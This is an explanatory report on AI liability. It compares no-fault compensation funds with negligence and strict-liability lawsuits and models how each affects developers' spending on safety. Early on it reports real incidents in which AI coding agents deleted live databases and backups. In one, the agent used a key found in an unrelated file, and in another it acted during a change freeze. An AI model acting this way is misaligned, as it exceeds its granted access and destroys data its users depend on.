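# Would no-fault compensation funds improve or weaken safety incentives for AI developers?

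## What is a no-fault compensation fund, and how does it differ from a lawsuit?

A no-fault compensation fund pays people for certain kinds of harm without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. The money usually comes from the firms whose activity creates the risk. The usual alternative is tort liability, the legal duty to pay damages to someone one has wrongfully harmed, which victims enforce by suing. The main no-fault system in the United States is workers' compensation, which employers fund. It pays for injuries at work and mostly replaces lawsuits against employers. *Workers' Compensation* (Murphy and Welch, 2026) reports that the system covered nearly 150 million jobs and paid $64.1 billion in benefits in 2023.

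"Fund" is a loose term. Private insurers paid 55.6% of that $64.1 billion, self-insured employers paid about a quarter, state funds paid only 13.3%, and the federal government covered the rest. The system is no-fault because of its rule for paying claims, regardless of who holds the money.

A company that expects to pay for the damage its product does has a reason to prevent that damage. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the company is to pay, and how much. Policy analysts have begun to suggest no-fault funds for harms caused by artificial intelligence (AI), which raises the question of whether a fund would make AI developers more or less careful than lawsuits do.

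### One deleted database, three claims

Suppose a picture-framing shop pays $100 a month for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The owner tells the agent to tidy up some old order files, and it deletes the shop's entire order database and the backups. The shop spends $10,000 rebuilding its records and loses $30,000 of income from orders it can no longer trace, for a total loss of $40,000.

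Accidents of this kind have happened. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on April 24, 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent had hit a login problem in a test environment, found a digital key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete storage at the cloud host, Railway, which required no confirmation. The OECD's incident entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Railway later restored the data, whereas in the invented case nothing is recovered. Nine months earlier, according to Fortune (2025), an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze meant to prevent any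 changes.

If the shop sues the developer for negligence, the developer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The shop must prove the four elements that FindLaw's *What Are the Elements of Negligence?* lists: duty, breach of duty, causation and damages.

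The shop may struggle to establish even the first element, duty. According to Lawfare, everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. But Ramakrishnan explains that there is no general duty to avoid causing purely financial loss, although financial loss that follows from property damage is treated differently. The shop's lawyer therefore needs to persuade the court that the deleted records were property and that the shop lost the $30,000 because they were destroyed. If the court sees only a financial loss, the claim may fail for lack of a duty.

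To show a breach, the shop has to show that the developer skipped a precaution worth taking. One standard test is the Hand formula, after the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss:

cost of precaution < probability of accident × loss

Suppose the developer could have made its agent ask for confirmation before any mass deletion, for $200,000 a year, and this would have prevented ten accidents a year like the shop's. The expected loss without this step is 10 × $40,000, or $400,000 a year, which is more than the step would have cost, so leaving it out was careless. If the step had cost $600,000 a year, leaving it out would have been reasonable, and the shop would bear its own loss.

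But the developer holds most of the figures. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) adds that the AI industry has no clear development standards for a court to measure a developer against, and that several companies often stand between the model and the victim. PocketOS, for example, was dealing with at least the maker of the agent, the developer of the model and the cloud host. The shop may also have made mistakes, perhaps by giving the agent access to its backups. If a jury puts 20% of the fault on the shop, the shop can recover $32,000 in most states, but nothing in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia or the District of Columbia, where any fault on the victim's side defeats the claim.

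A contract can also limit what a customer recovers in a lawsuit. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a clause from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* that excludes damages for lost data and lost profits and limits liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, apart from a stated exception. Under terms like those, the framing shop could recover at most $1,200. *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025) describes a change in Cursor's terms that makes users bear all the risks of relying on its AI suggestions. Courts do not necessarily enforce every such clause, but a small business would have to pay a lawyer to find out whether its own is enforceable.

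If the shop meets all of these requirements, it gets its full $40,000, minus legal costs, from the developer or the developer's liability insurer. It is paid when the two sides settle or the courts finish, so the date isn't known in advance.

A strict liability suit is simpler because the injurer pays for harm it caused, however careful it was, so the argument about the confirmation step drops out. The most likely version is products liability, which Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* describes as the area of law covering injuries and property damage from defective products. The shop would still have to show that the agent was defective, that the defect caused the deletion, and what the deletion cost, but not where in the design or training the flaw arose. It is uncertain whether the shop could sue this way, because Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has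 clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. The payer and the sum would be the same as in the negligence suit. The shop might be paid sooner with one large dispute gone, but the developer could still fight over the contract and over what counts as property.

Now suppose a no-fault fund covers the loss. According to Haykel, such a fund needs only to verify that the harm occurred and that it falls within a covered category, such as business disruption caused by an agent's errors. The shop submits the agent's activity log, the bill for rebuilding the records and last year's accounts. It must still show that the agent deleted the files, but it doesn't have to prove carelessness. Its own mistake with the backups no longer counts against it.

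The fund pays according to a schedule fixed beforehand. If the schedule follows the pattern of workers' compensation and covers all repair costs and two-thirds of lost income, the shop receives $30,000 ($10,000 for repairs and $20,000 for income), perhaps within 60 days if the fund's rules set such a deadline. The shop bears the remaining $10,000 of its loss. If it sued instead, with even odds of winning $40,000 and legal costs of $10,000 either way, it would net $10,000 on average, so the fund is the better deal. A shop with a very strong case and low legal costs might prefer to sue.

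The $30,000 comes from a pool that every developer pays into. In a successful lawsuit, the developer whose agent deleted the files, or its insurer, pays. With a fund, that developer might bear nearly all of the cost or almost none, depending on how the fund sets contributions.

### The bargain behind workers' compensation

Under workers' compensation, injured workers likewise give up the chance of a full award for a smaller but more certain one. Before American states adopted it in the early twentieth century, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence. Even then, the employer could defeat the claim by showing that the worker had accepted the known risks of the job, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker's own carelessness had contributed to it. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes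 how each system was meant to work. Negligence law would pay full damages to the minority of injured workers who could prove their case, while workers' compensation would pay everyone injured at work, but no more than two-thirds of their lost income.

The Congressional Research Service's *Workers' Compensation* describes roughly these modern terms, with many differences between states. The injured worker gets medical care for the injury with no deductible or co-payment. A worker who cannot work at all generally gets two-thirds of the previous wage, so someone who earned $900 a week receives $600, unless the state's maximum is lower. Cash payments start after a waiting period of several days, which keeps the most minor injuries out of the system. For some permanent injuries, the law sets the benefit directly. Federal employees who lose an arm, for example, receive benefits for 312 weeks. State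 legislatures set very different amounts. In 2015 the maximum state award for an arm ranged from $48,840 in Alabama to $859,634 in Nevada.

In return, the worker gives up the right to sue the employer, including for pain and suffering and for punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award as punishment. Under this rule, which lawyers call the exclusive remedy, people covered by a fund may claim from it but may not sue the injurer. However, a worker can generally still sue a third party that shares responsibility for the injury, and some workers sue their employers, arguing that the conduct was so bad that it amounted to intentional harm.

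Employers pay whether or not they did anything wrong. In return, they gain protection from lawsuits and a cost they can predict and insure. According to the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, workers get timely care and payments, and employers avoid costly legal defense.

Employers and workers could not easily have made this bargain by private contract, so it took legislation to bind both sides. After an accident, some employers offered benefits to workers who agreed not to sue, but workers could refuse and go to court. Other employers asked workers to give up the right to sue before any accident happened, but courts generally refused to enforce those agreements. The liability caps in AI companies' terms of service also limit claims in advance, but users get no guaranteed benefits in exchange.

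### Four choices inside one phrase

A no-fault fund combines four decisions that a legislature could make separately, though people often discuss it as a single policy.

One question is whether fault affects the victim's claim. In workers' compensation, it does not. Strict liability also ignores whether the injurer was careless, so a legal system can drop fault without creating a fund or ending lawsuits.

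No-fault systems also differ in whether victims may still sue. Under workers' compensation, most American workers may not sue their employers, but railroad workers are outside that system and sue under a federal statute. Texas lets employers opt out of workers' compensation, and those that do can be sued. Haykel points to two halfway arrangements. No-fault car insurance leaves people free to sue over injuries above a set level of severity, and the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter.

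No-fault schemes also differ in who contributes and how much. Workers' compensation insurance commonly uses experience rating, which adjusts a firm's premium to its own past claims. A flat levy is a charge per firm or per unit of output that does not depend on how safe the firm is. The federal fund for coal miners with black lung disease, which pays when no responsible mine operator does, draws on an excise tax on coal. Some schemes charge the industry nothing. For example, general government revenue pays for the federal program that compensates nuclear weapons workers.

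For example, two AI developers of equal size might contribute to a fund that pays $30,000 for each deleted database. If the first developer's agents deleted 10 databases in a year and the second's deleted 30, the fund would pay $1.2 million. Under a flat levy, each developer would owe $600,000. If the fund charged each developer the cost of its own claims, the first would owe $300,000 and the second $900,000.

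Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or to claim more, when someone else bears the cost. It can affect developers whose contributions to the fund stay the same whatever they do, and customers who know the fund will cover their losses. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it might owe, so the part it cannot pay does not deter it. For example, a developer with $5 million in assets has no more to lose from a $500 million lawsuit than from a $5 million one.

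The last decision is who inspects the firms that pay in. It could be the fund itself, private insurers, a government agency, or nobody. American workplaces have more than one kind of oversight. Spieler (2017), in *(Re)assessing the Grand Bargain*, separates preventive workplace regulation from the no-fault compensation system, and the two operate side by side. Insurers also run safety programs, called loss control, that use inspections, advice and policy conditions to prevent accidents. These programs help employers lower their claims and hence their premiums.

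Workers' compensation pays without inquiring into fault, bars workers from suing their employer, bases premiums partly on the employer's record, and has insurers as well as government inspect workplaces. A fund for AI harms could copy only some of these features. For instance, it could pay without proof of fault but charge every developer the same amount and leave the right to sue intact. Each choice may affect safety differently, and two choices within the same fund could have opposite effects. A state that replaced lawsuits with workers' compensation changed several of these features at once, so its accident figures before and after cannot show on their own which change mattered. This report therefore covers the evidence on each choice separately.

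## Who pays for AI harms now, and what funds have been proposed?

In December 2026 the framing shop would still have to sue for compensation. Congress is moving slowly on AI legislation, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes suits under existing laws as one of the main near-term ways to get compensation in the United States. The no-fault funds that scholars have designed for AI are still proposals.

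### The American bet on lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

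That argument works only if developers are liable, and often nobody knows whether they are. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt current cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Few precedents settle who pays when an agent goes rogue, or how careful a developer has to be. The user's instructions also shape what an agent does, so a developer can blame the user. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acted on its own. Stanciuc also reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable.

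On October 9, 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland notes that the group did not say what would happen to developers that failed to comply. A warning like this may worry a developer, but it gives the framing shop no claim to money.

Several bills would settle parts of the question. They differ mainly in what a victim would have to prove.

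The bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc describes the test for developers as whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. This resembles negligence, because a developer that set reasonable limits would presumably owe nothing even if its agent hacked a bank. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports the senators' argument that liability would give companies more incentive to combat such attacks. The framing shop would probably gain nothing from the bill, since it had given the agent access to its files. PocketOS might have a better argument, because the agent there used a key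 it found in an unrelated file.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broader proposal, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on October 7, 2026. Targeted News Service lists it as a discussion draft, which a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill. As Stanciuc summarizes it, developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, a standard called strict liability. Under that standard, a developer that reasonably left out the $600,000 confirmation step in the earlier example could owe the framing shop its full $40,000.

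Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. One such third party could be a customer whose picture the shop misplaced after losing its records. Unlike the shop, this customer never accepted terms of service that cap the developer's damages.

Hawley has also backed products liability. He and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can sue the maker. The act would settle whether software is a product or a service, a question Ramakrishnan found open in state courts. The shop would still have to convince a court that the agent was defective.

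The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written a strict liability bill for legislators to adopt. It compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting and storing explosives, which stay dangerous even with safeguards. It argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few laboratories hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices. It also argues that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms, which can do little to test or fix the underlying model. The contract that capped the framing shop's claim at $1,200 has a similar effect.

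The institute's point about evidence supports a no-fault fund just as well, but all of these bills work through courts. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### What changes in Europe in December 2026

The European Commission proposed two directives on this subject in 2022. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over carelessness by making companies disclose evidence and, in some cases, shifting the burden of proof onto them. The Commission withdrew it in February 2025. In *Who Foots the Bill?*, Tran links the withdrawal to widespread criticism of the directive's limited scope, and argues that even if adopted, it would not have covered harm from opaque systems when that harm had no identifiable or foreseeable cause.

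The other proposal, the revised Product Liability Directive, became law. It entered into force on December 9, 2024, and applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Manufacturers must pay for harm from a defective product even if they were careful, and software counts as a product. Courts may also presume a defect in some cases where the technology makes one too difficult to prove. The directive goes much further than settled American law. But a manufacturer can generally escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defense may matter often for AI, because developers do not fully understand their own products.

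The directive also protects people rather than businesses. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and private data. If a coding agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of recovering them. The framing shop's order database is business data, so the shop would have to claim under its contract or national law instead.

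### Insurers are writing AI out of ordinary policies

A victim who wins a lawsuit collects little if the defendant can't pay, so for many victims the defendant's insurance matters as much as the law. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader AI exclusion for several specialized types of liability policy. Because insurers choose whether to use these clauses, two similar businesses may have different coverage.

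Suppose a garden center's chatbot tells a customer to mix two chemicals, and the customer wins $2 million for the resulting injuries. The garden center's insurer would ordinarily pay up to the policy's limit, but if the policy excludes such claims, the garden center has to pay. If it has $300,000 in assets, the customer can collect at most that much from it and would have to pursue the chatbot's developer for the rest.

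Going without insurance could make companies more or less careful. A wealthy company without insurance bears the whole cost of an accident and may take more care. The garden center can't pay damages above $300,000, so it may have less reason to prevent larger harms, and it also loses any safety advice an insurer would have given about the chatbot. A fund could pay the injured customer what the garden center can't, but, like the insurers, it would have to decide what to charge for a risk with a short claims history.

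### Funds that would charge the industry

Haykel sorts policies for AI agents by their relationship to liability. Lawsuits are the "stick", which deters harm and compensates victims. The "carrot" is immunity from lawsuits, which companies earn by accepting measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Immunity is meant to make companies more open about their practices, since victims couldn't use the information against them in court. No-fault compensation is the "net". Without it, immunity would leave a victim such as the framing shop unable to sue and with no other way to claim compensation.

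Haykel's two halfway models for the net, no-fault car insurance and the federal oil spill fund, would treat a careless firm differently. In car insurance, each driver pays a premium that usually reflects their own record. The oil spill fund has drawn on a per-barrel tax that is the same for careful and careless shippers. It therefore puts pressure on an individual polluter mainly through its right to recover from that polluter what it paid out.

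In *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (*Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2021), Olivia Erdélyi and Gábor Erdélyi propose guarantee schemes to address a narrower problem. Courts generally limit liability to foreseeable harm, but some AI systems cause harm that nobody foresaw. The idea comes from financial regulation, where deposit insurance pays a failed bank's customers. The schemes would pay claims that are extremely hard or impossible to win in court, so ordinary lawsuits would continue alongside them.

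The industry would provide at least part of the money. In their view, how to set the contributions depends on whether the schemes should also steer the direction of AI development, which makes deterrence optional. Their main concern is that unpredictable court decisions make the risks of investing in AI and using it impossible to calculate. Unforeseeable harm is hard to deter because a developer cannot take a specific precaution against an accident it hasn't imagined. But the developer can still test for longer or release a product to fewer people at first, and a charge that rose with claims would reward both.

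A more detailed European design ties a fund to the EU's AI Act, which sets safety requirements for AI systems according to their risk. The fund would pay for physical and mental injuries from systems the act classes as high-risk. Victims would not have to show a defect, because arguments about defects would delay payment. A published list of injuries would speed up simple claims, which one assessor could decide. A panel of three would decide complex claims. Lawsuits would remain the only remedy for property damage and financial loss, so the fund would again pay the framing shop nothing.

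Providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, would pay into the fund. For providers outside the EU, the distributor would pay. The reasoning is that these companies profit from the risk and have the most control over it, so they might respond to a financial incentive to reduce it. But the design has no formula for setting contributions, and whether the incentive exists depends on that formula.

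The existing funds that inspired the design mostly charge contributors according to how much of an activity they carry out. The international fund for oil pollution charges companies a fixed sum for each ton of oil they receive by sea, but only if they receive more than 150,000 tons a year. Germany's fund for victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers divides its costs among insurers by the number and type of vehicles they cover. New Zealand's accident scheme, which largely replaced lawsuits over personal injury, collects part of its money through a charge on fuel, so people who drive more pay more, but careful and reckless drivers pay the same amount per liter.

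An AI fund modeled on oil spill funds might charge developers for every million tasks their agents complete and exempt small developers. This would be easy to administer, but it would give developers a reason to sell less and no reason to make each task safer.

Under the European design, the fund might get the right to recover its payments from whoever was legally responsible, which could restore some of the pressure on providers. If it recovered its money in four cases out of ten, a provider would directly pay about 40% of the compensation for injuries from its systems, on top of its regular contribution. A fund that handles thousands of claims would be better informed in court than a single injured person, though it would face the same legal obstacles. The proposal says the overall effect on prevention could be negative and leaves the question to future economic research.

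The legal scholar Anat Lior would build on existing compulsory insurance, such as car insurance, because insurers already collect premiums and handle claims. But car insurance would make deterrence difficult, because the owner of a self-driving car would normally buy the policy while the software developer controls most of the risk. A crash would cost the developer money only if the insurer recovered some from the developer, or if premiums rose enough to make owners buy a different car.

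### A publicly funded scheme for supervised tests

Tran's proposal concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under official supervision while the regulator relaxes some rules. Britain's financial regulator launched the first in 2015. Companies in these programs generally remain liable for the harm they cause. The EU's AI Act makes providers in its sandboxes fully liable to third parties, and Utah disclaims liability for harm caused in its program.

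Tran argues this arrangement fails victims. People who sue for negligence often rely on showing that a company broke a safety rule, but in a sandbox the regulator may have suspended it. Even with the rule in place, the system may be too opaque for anyone to trace what went wrong, or several companies may have contributed to the harm. Some harms, such as discrimination by a widely used hiring system, may also cost more to compensate than a start-up can pay.

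Tran therefore proposes that governments pay, through a no-fault scheme like those for vaccine injuries. There were 28 national vaccine-injury programs in December 2019, and two years later more than 130 countries had one for COVID-19 vaccines. A government that promotes vaccination accepts some responsibility for the few people whom vaccines injure, and Tran reasons that a government that designs and supervises an AI experiment shares responsibility for the results. The scheme would also spare small companies, especially in poorer countries, costs that only large competitors could afford.

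Because public money would pay the victims, the scheme itself would not penalize companies financially for carelessness. Tran responds that deterrence and compensation are separate goals, and that paying victims from another source need not make companies careless if other forms of liability remain. The scheme would therefore run alongside strict liability.

This answer is sound in principle, but it depends on someone continuing to bring strict liability claims. A patient whom the government has fully compensated has little reason to spend years suing a start-up. The threat of liability would survive if the scheme paid only part of the loss, or if the government sued to recover its money. Tran also warns that suspending fines in sandboxes can weaken deterrence, and that companies may shop around for the sandbox with the loosest rules. A loose sandbox would be even more attractive if the government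 also paid for accidents.

In *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, a shorter paper on the same proposal, Tran (2025) leaves two of the main choices to later research: whether the scheme should supplement or replace lawsuits, and how governments and companies should divide the cost.

### The proposals side by side

The table compares the proposals and Haykel's two models on the four choices a legislature has to make. None of the AI proposals would clearly combine an exclusive remedy with experience rating, as workers' compensation does.

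| Proposal or model | Must victims prove carelessness? | Can victims still sue? | Who pays in, and how much? | Who inspects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee schemes (Erdélyi and Erdélyi) | No | Yes | The industry pays at least part; formula open | Regulators, under wider AI rules |
| Fund tied to the EU's AI Act | No | Yes for property and financial loss; unclear for injuries | Providers or distributors; formula open | Authorities that enforce the AI Act |
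| Wider compulsory insurance (Lior) | Depends on the type of policy | Depends on the type of policy | Policyholders; insurers set premiums | Insurers, if they choose to |
| Sandbox scheme (Tran) | No | Yes in the main proposal; the shorter paper leaves it open | Governments; any share for companies is open | The regulator that runs the sandbox |
| No-fault car insurance (Haykel) | No | Only over severe injuries | Drivers, usually according to their record | State licensing and vehicle authorities |
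| Oil spill fund (Haykel) | No | Yes; the fund can also recover its payments | Oil companies, by the barrel | The Coast Guard, among others |

The industry would pay into both the guarantee schemes and the fund tied to the AI Act, but neither proposal specifies how contributions would be priced. Tran's scheme doesn't need a pricing method while governments pay everything, but it will need one once companies have to contribute. Wider compulsory insurance would leave pricing to insurers, some of which currently exclude AI from their policies. Proposals for catastrophic losses give more detail on pricing, including one for a government guarantee whose fee would be based on a survey of experts, but they cover disasters rather than everyday losses like the framing shop's.

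## In theory, when does a fund make a developer more or less careful than a lawsuit?

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard economic model of how liability affects a firm's spending on safety, which can also be used to compare lawsuits with funds.

A firm spends x on care, which covers anything that makes an accident less likely, such as testing a product for longer. An accident causing harm H then happens with probability p(x). More care lowers the probability, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. Society bears both the cost of care and the average cost of accidents, so it wants this sum to be as small as possible:

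x + p(x)H

A firm that pays for all the harm it causes faces the same sum, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Most firms expect to pay for only part of the harm. The cost share, s, is the fraction of the cost of one additional harm that finally falls on the firm that caused it. A firm with a cost share of s minimizes this sum instead:

x + s·p(x)H

The smaller s is, the less the firm spends on care. In a lawsuit, two things determine it:

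s = chance that a victim collects × fraction of the harm awarded

A fund has three:

s = share of harms claimed × share of harm paid × share of each claim charged back to the firm

If the fund charged the developer half of the $30,000 it paid the framing shop, the developer would bear $15,000, or 37.5% of the shop's $40,000 loss. If only 80% of such shops filed claims, the developer's cost share would be 30%.

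### An invented example

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that could cause a single accident costing $1,000 million. With no spending on care, the probability of the accident is 10%. Spending lowers it according to this formula, with x in millions of dollars:

p(x) = 0.10 × e^(−x/10)

Each additional $1 million of safety spending cuts the remaining probability of an accident by about a tenth. The first million lowers it from 10% to about 9%, which avoids roughly $9.5 million of expected harm. The twenty-fourth million would avoid less than $1 million. Applying the Hand formula to each million in turn, the best amount for society is therefore about $23 million, which leaves a 1% chance of an accident.

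A developer with a cost share of s stops spending when another million would save it only a million. Mathematically, that is where the slope of x + s·p(x)H is zero:

1 = 10s × e^(−x/10), so p = 0.01/s

If s is 0.10 or less, even the first million isn't worth spending, and the probability stays at its ceiling of 10%.

Suppose one victim in four wins full damages in court, however careful the developer was. The developer's cost share is then 0.25, and it chooses a 4% chance of an accident. Under a fund, suppose victims claim for 80% of the harm, the fund pays two-thirds of each loss, and it charges half of each payment back to the developer. The cost share is 0.80 × 2/3 × 0.50, or about 0.27, and the developer chooses a 3.75% chance. A flat levy doesn't rise after an accident, so the cost share is 0 and the developer chooses a 10% chance.

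| Arrangement | Cost share | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears all harm | 1.00 | $23.0 million | 1% | $33.0 million |
| Fund, full charge-back | 0.53 | $16.7 million | 1.9% | $35.5 million |
| Fund, half charged back | 0.27 | $9.8 million | 3.75% | $47.3 million |
| Lawsuit | 0.25 | $9.2 million | 4% | $49.2 million |
| Flat levy | 0 | $0 | 10% | $100 million |

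The fund and the lawsuit make the developer equally careful when both leave it with the same share of the cost. If c is the share the fund charges back to the developer, this happens when 0.80 × 2/3 × c = 0.25, so c is about 47%. A fund that charges back more than this makes the developer more careful than the lawsuit does. If the fund charges back less than about 19%, the developer spends nothing on care.

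The break-even point depends heavily on how much victims would win in court. If half of them won full damages, the fund would have to charge the developer 94% of its payments to match the lawsuits. But the framing shop's contract capped its claim at $1,200, or 3% of its loss. Even if every such shop won that sum, a fund that paid $30,000 to 80% of them would put more pressure on the developer if it charged back more than 5%.

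The calculation so far leaves out the developer's own legal costs, which also give it a reason to avoid accidents. Shavell cites estimates that administering the liability system, including paying lawyers, costs a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. If the developer expected to spend $50 million on its defense after an accident, the lawsuit's cost share would rise to 0.30 and the accident probability would drop to 3.3%, slightly lower than under the fund.

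Liability insurance can make a developer facing lawsuits less careful. If the developer's premiums eventually recovered only half of what the insurer paid out, the lawsuit's cost share would drop from 0.25 to 0.125, and the accident probability would double to 8%. A fair comparison therefore has to count the charge-back in both systems. Shavell shows that insurance need not weaken care if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and price accordingly. If the insurer cannot, a firm that dislikes risk will generally buy only partial coverage, which leaves it some reason to be careful.

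### Charging firms more than victims receive

Even with full charge-back, the chance of an accident under the fund in the example is still 1.9%, because the developer pays for only part of the harm. Some victims never claim, and the others receive only two-thirds of their losses.

The fund could correct this by charging the developer about $1.88 for each dollar the fund pays out. The expected charge for the accident would then be the full $1,000 million. Courts can use the same method. Under Shavell's formula, an injurer that pays for only one harm in four owes four times the damages when it does pay. This is his main economic justification for punitive damages.

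Arlen (1993) argues in *Compensation Systems and Efficient Deterrence* that a fund has an advantage here because it can separate what a firm pays from what a victim gets. People may not want to buy insurance against pain or grief, since money does little to replace what they lost. A fund might therefore reasonably cover only medical bills and lost income, but the firm should still pay for the whole risk. Arlen cites evidence that American blue-collar workers received $300 to $600 a year in extra wages for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Ten thousand such workers would together receive $3 million to $6 million for a risk expected to kill one of them, which is far more than almost any victim's lost earnings. The fund could use the difference for its running costs or share it among everyone exposed to the risk.

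Arlen was responding to a proposed fund for people poisoned by toxic substances. The fund would at first have charged companies a flat share of their revenue, but she wanted charges to reflect risk from the start, using measures such as the type of waste a company produced and its compliance with safety rules. A fund for AI could also base charges on risk before it had a claims history, if its administrators could find measures that predict accidents.

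A surcharge would be hard to set, because the fund would have to estimate how many harms go unclaimed. The surcharge would also make each claim more expensive for the developer, giving it more reason to prevent accidents but also more reason to discourage claims.

### Why a negligence standard can work with few lawsuits

Negligence law, unlike the lawsuit in the example, treats careful and careless developers differently. A developer that meets the standard of reasonable care owes nothing, while one that falls just short may have to pay for all the harm. This jump in cost gives developers a strong reason to meet the standard.

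Suppose the court requires the ideal $23 million of care. A developer that meets the standard spends $23 million and pays no damages. A careless developer would spend far more than that in total if it always paid for all the harm. But if it expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, its cheapest plan is to spend $9.2 million on care and expect to pay $10 million in damages, for a total of $19.2 million. The developer therefore ignores the standard, and the accident probability is 4%.

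Negligence law can deter well even when few lawsuits succeed. If careless developers expected to pay at least 37% of the harm, meeting the $23 million standard would be cheaper than ignoring it, so they would take full care even though nearly two-thirds of the harm caused by carelessness went unpaid. With the 25% figure, a court could lower the standard to $19 million, which would be just cheap enough to meet. That would bring the accident probability down to 1.5%, a better result than even the fund with full charge-back.

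A negligence rule works only if courts set a sensible standard of care and judge correctly who met it, which requires knowing what precautions cost and how much they reduce risk. Under strict liability, courts need only measure the harm and identify who caused it, and a fund that charges firms for the claims against them needs much the same information. Courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence, according to Lawfare. Since AI has few settled standards, a developer may not know how much care courts will require. Shavell finds that modest uncertainty can make firms take too much care, because a little extra spending protects them against a court's mistake. But if a firm can predict that courts will require too little care, it will take only that much.

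Courts also cannot observe some precautions. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A comparable case in AI might be how closely engineers read the logs of a failed test. Negligence law cannot easily require such precautions, but a developer that pays for every accident has a reason to take them.

### Care and the amount of activity

A firm can reduce accidents by being more careful or by doing less of the risky activity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) explains that for drivers, activity is the number of miles they drive and care is how cautiously they drive each mile. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how those two rules affect care and activity.

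For an AI agent, activity might be the number of tasks it completes. Suppose each task costs 10 cents to run and causes 4 cents of harm on average. A confirmation step costs 1 cent per task and cuts the average harm to 1 cent. Competition keeps the price equal to the developer's costs.

A developer that pays for all harm adds the step because doing so lowers its cost for the task from 14 cents to 12. Customers pay 12 cents, the full cost of the task to society.

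Under a well-run negligence rule, the developer also adds the step, since leaving it out would be careless. But the developer doesn't pay for the remaining 1 cent of harm, so the price is 11 cents. Customers then buy some tasks that cost society more than the tasks are worth to them.

Suppose a fund charges every developer a flat levy of 4 cents per task. Adding the confirmation step would raise the developer's costs from 14 to 15 cents without lowering the levy, so the developer leaves it out. Customers pay 14 cents and buy fewer tasks, but each task is as dangerous as before. Total harm would be as low as it is with the step only if customers bought a quarter as many tasks as they would at 12 cents.

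A developer with a large market share is a partial exception. If it has enough accidents to raise the levy for everyone, it pays part of the increase itself.

One proposed fund for crashes involving self-driving cars is designed to address the weakness of a flat charge. A tax on each car sold would pay for the fund, and manufacturers that wanted its protection from lawsuits would have to share data and join a program to improve their designs. The tax might reduce the number of cars on the road, but any improvement in the cars' safety would have to come from the program or other pressures.

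Controlling how much of an activity takes place matters most when the activity stays dangerous even with good precautions. American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both highly dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) calls the requirement that the activity be uncommon a serious mistake, because it exempts every common dangerous activity. If AI agents become as common as cars, it could keep them under negligence law however much harm they cause.

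Care and activity can also affect each other. According to *A Revised Model of Unilateral Accidents*, the right level of care generally depends on how much of the activity takes place. This is likely true of software, because a developer can test an agent once and sell it many times. If a levy reduced sales, some safety testing might no longer be worth its cost.

### Delay, reputation and the victim's own care

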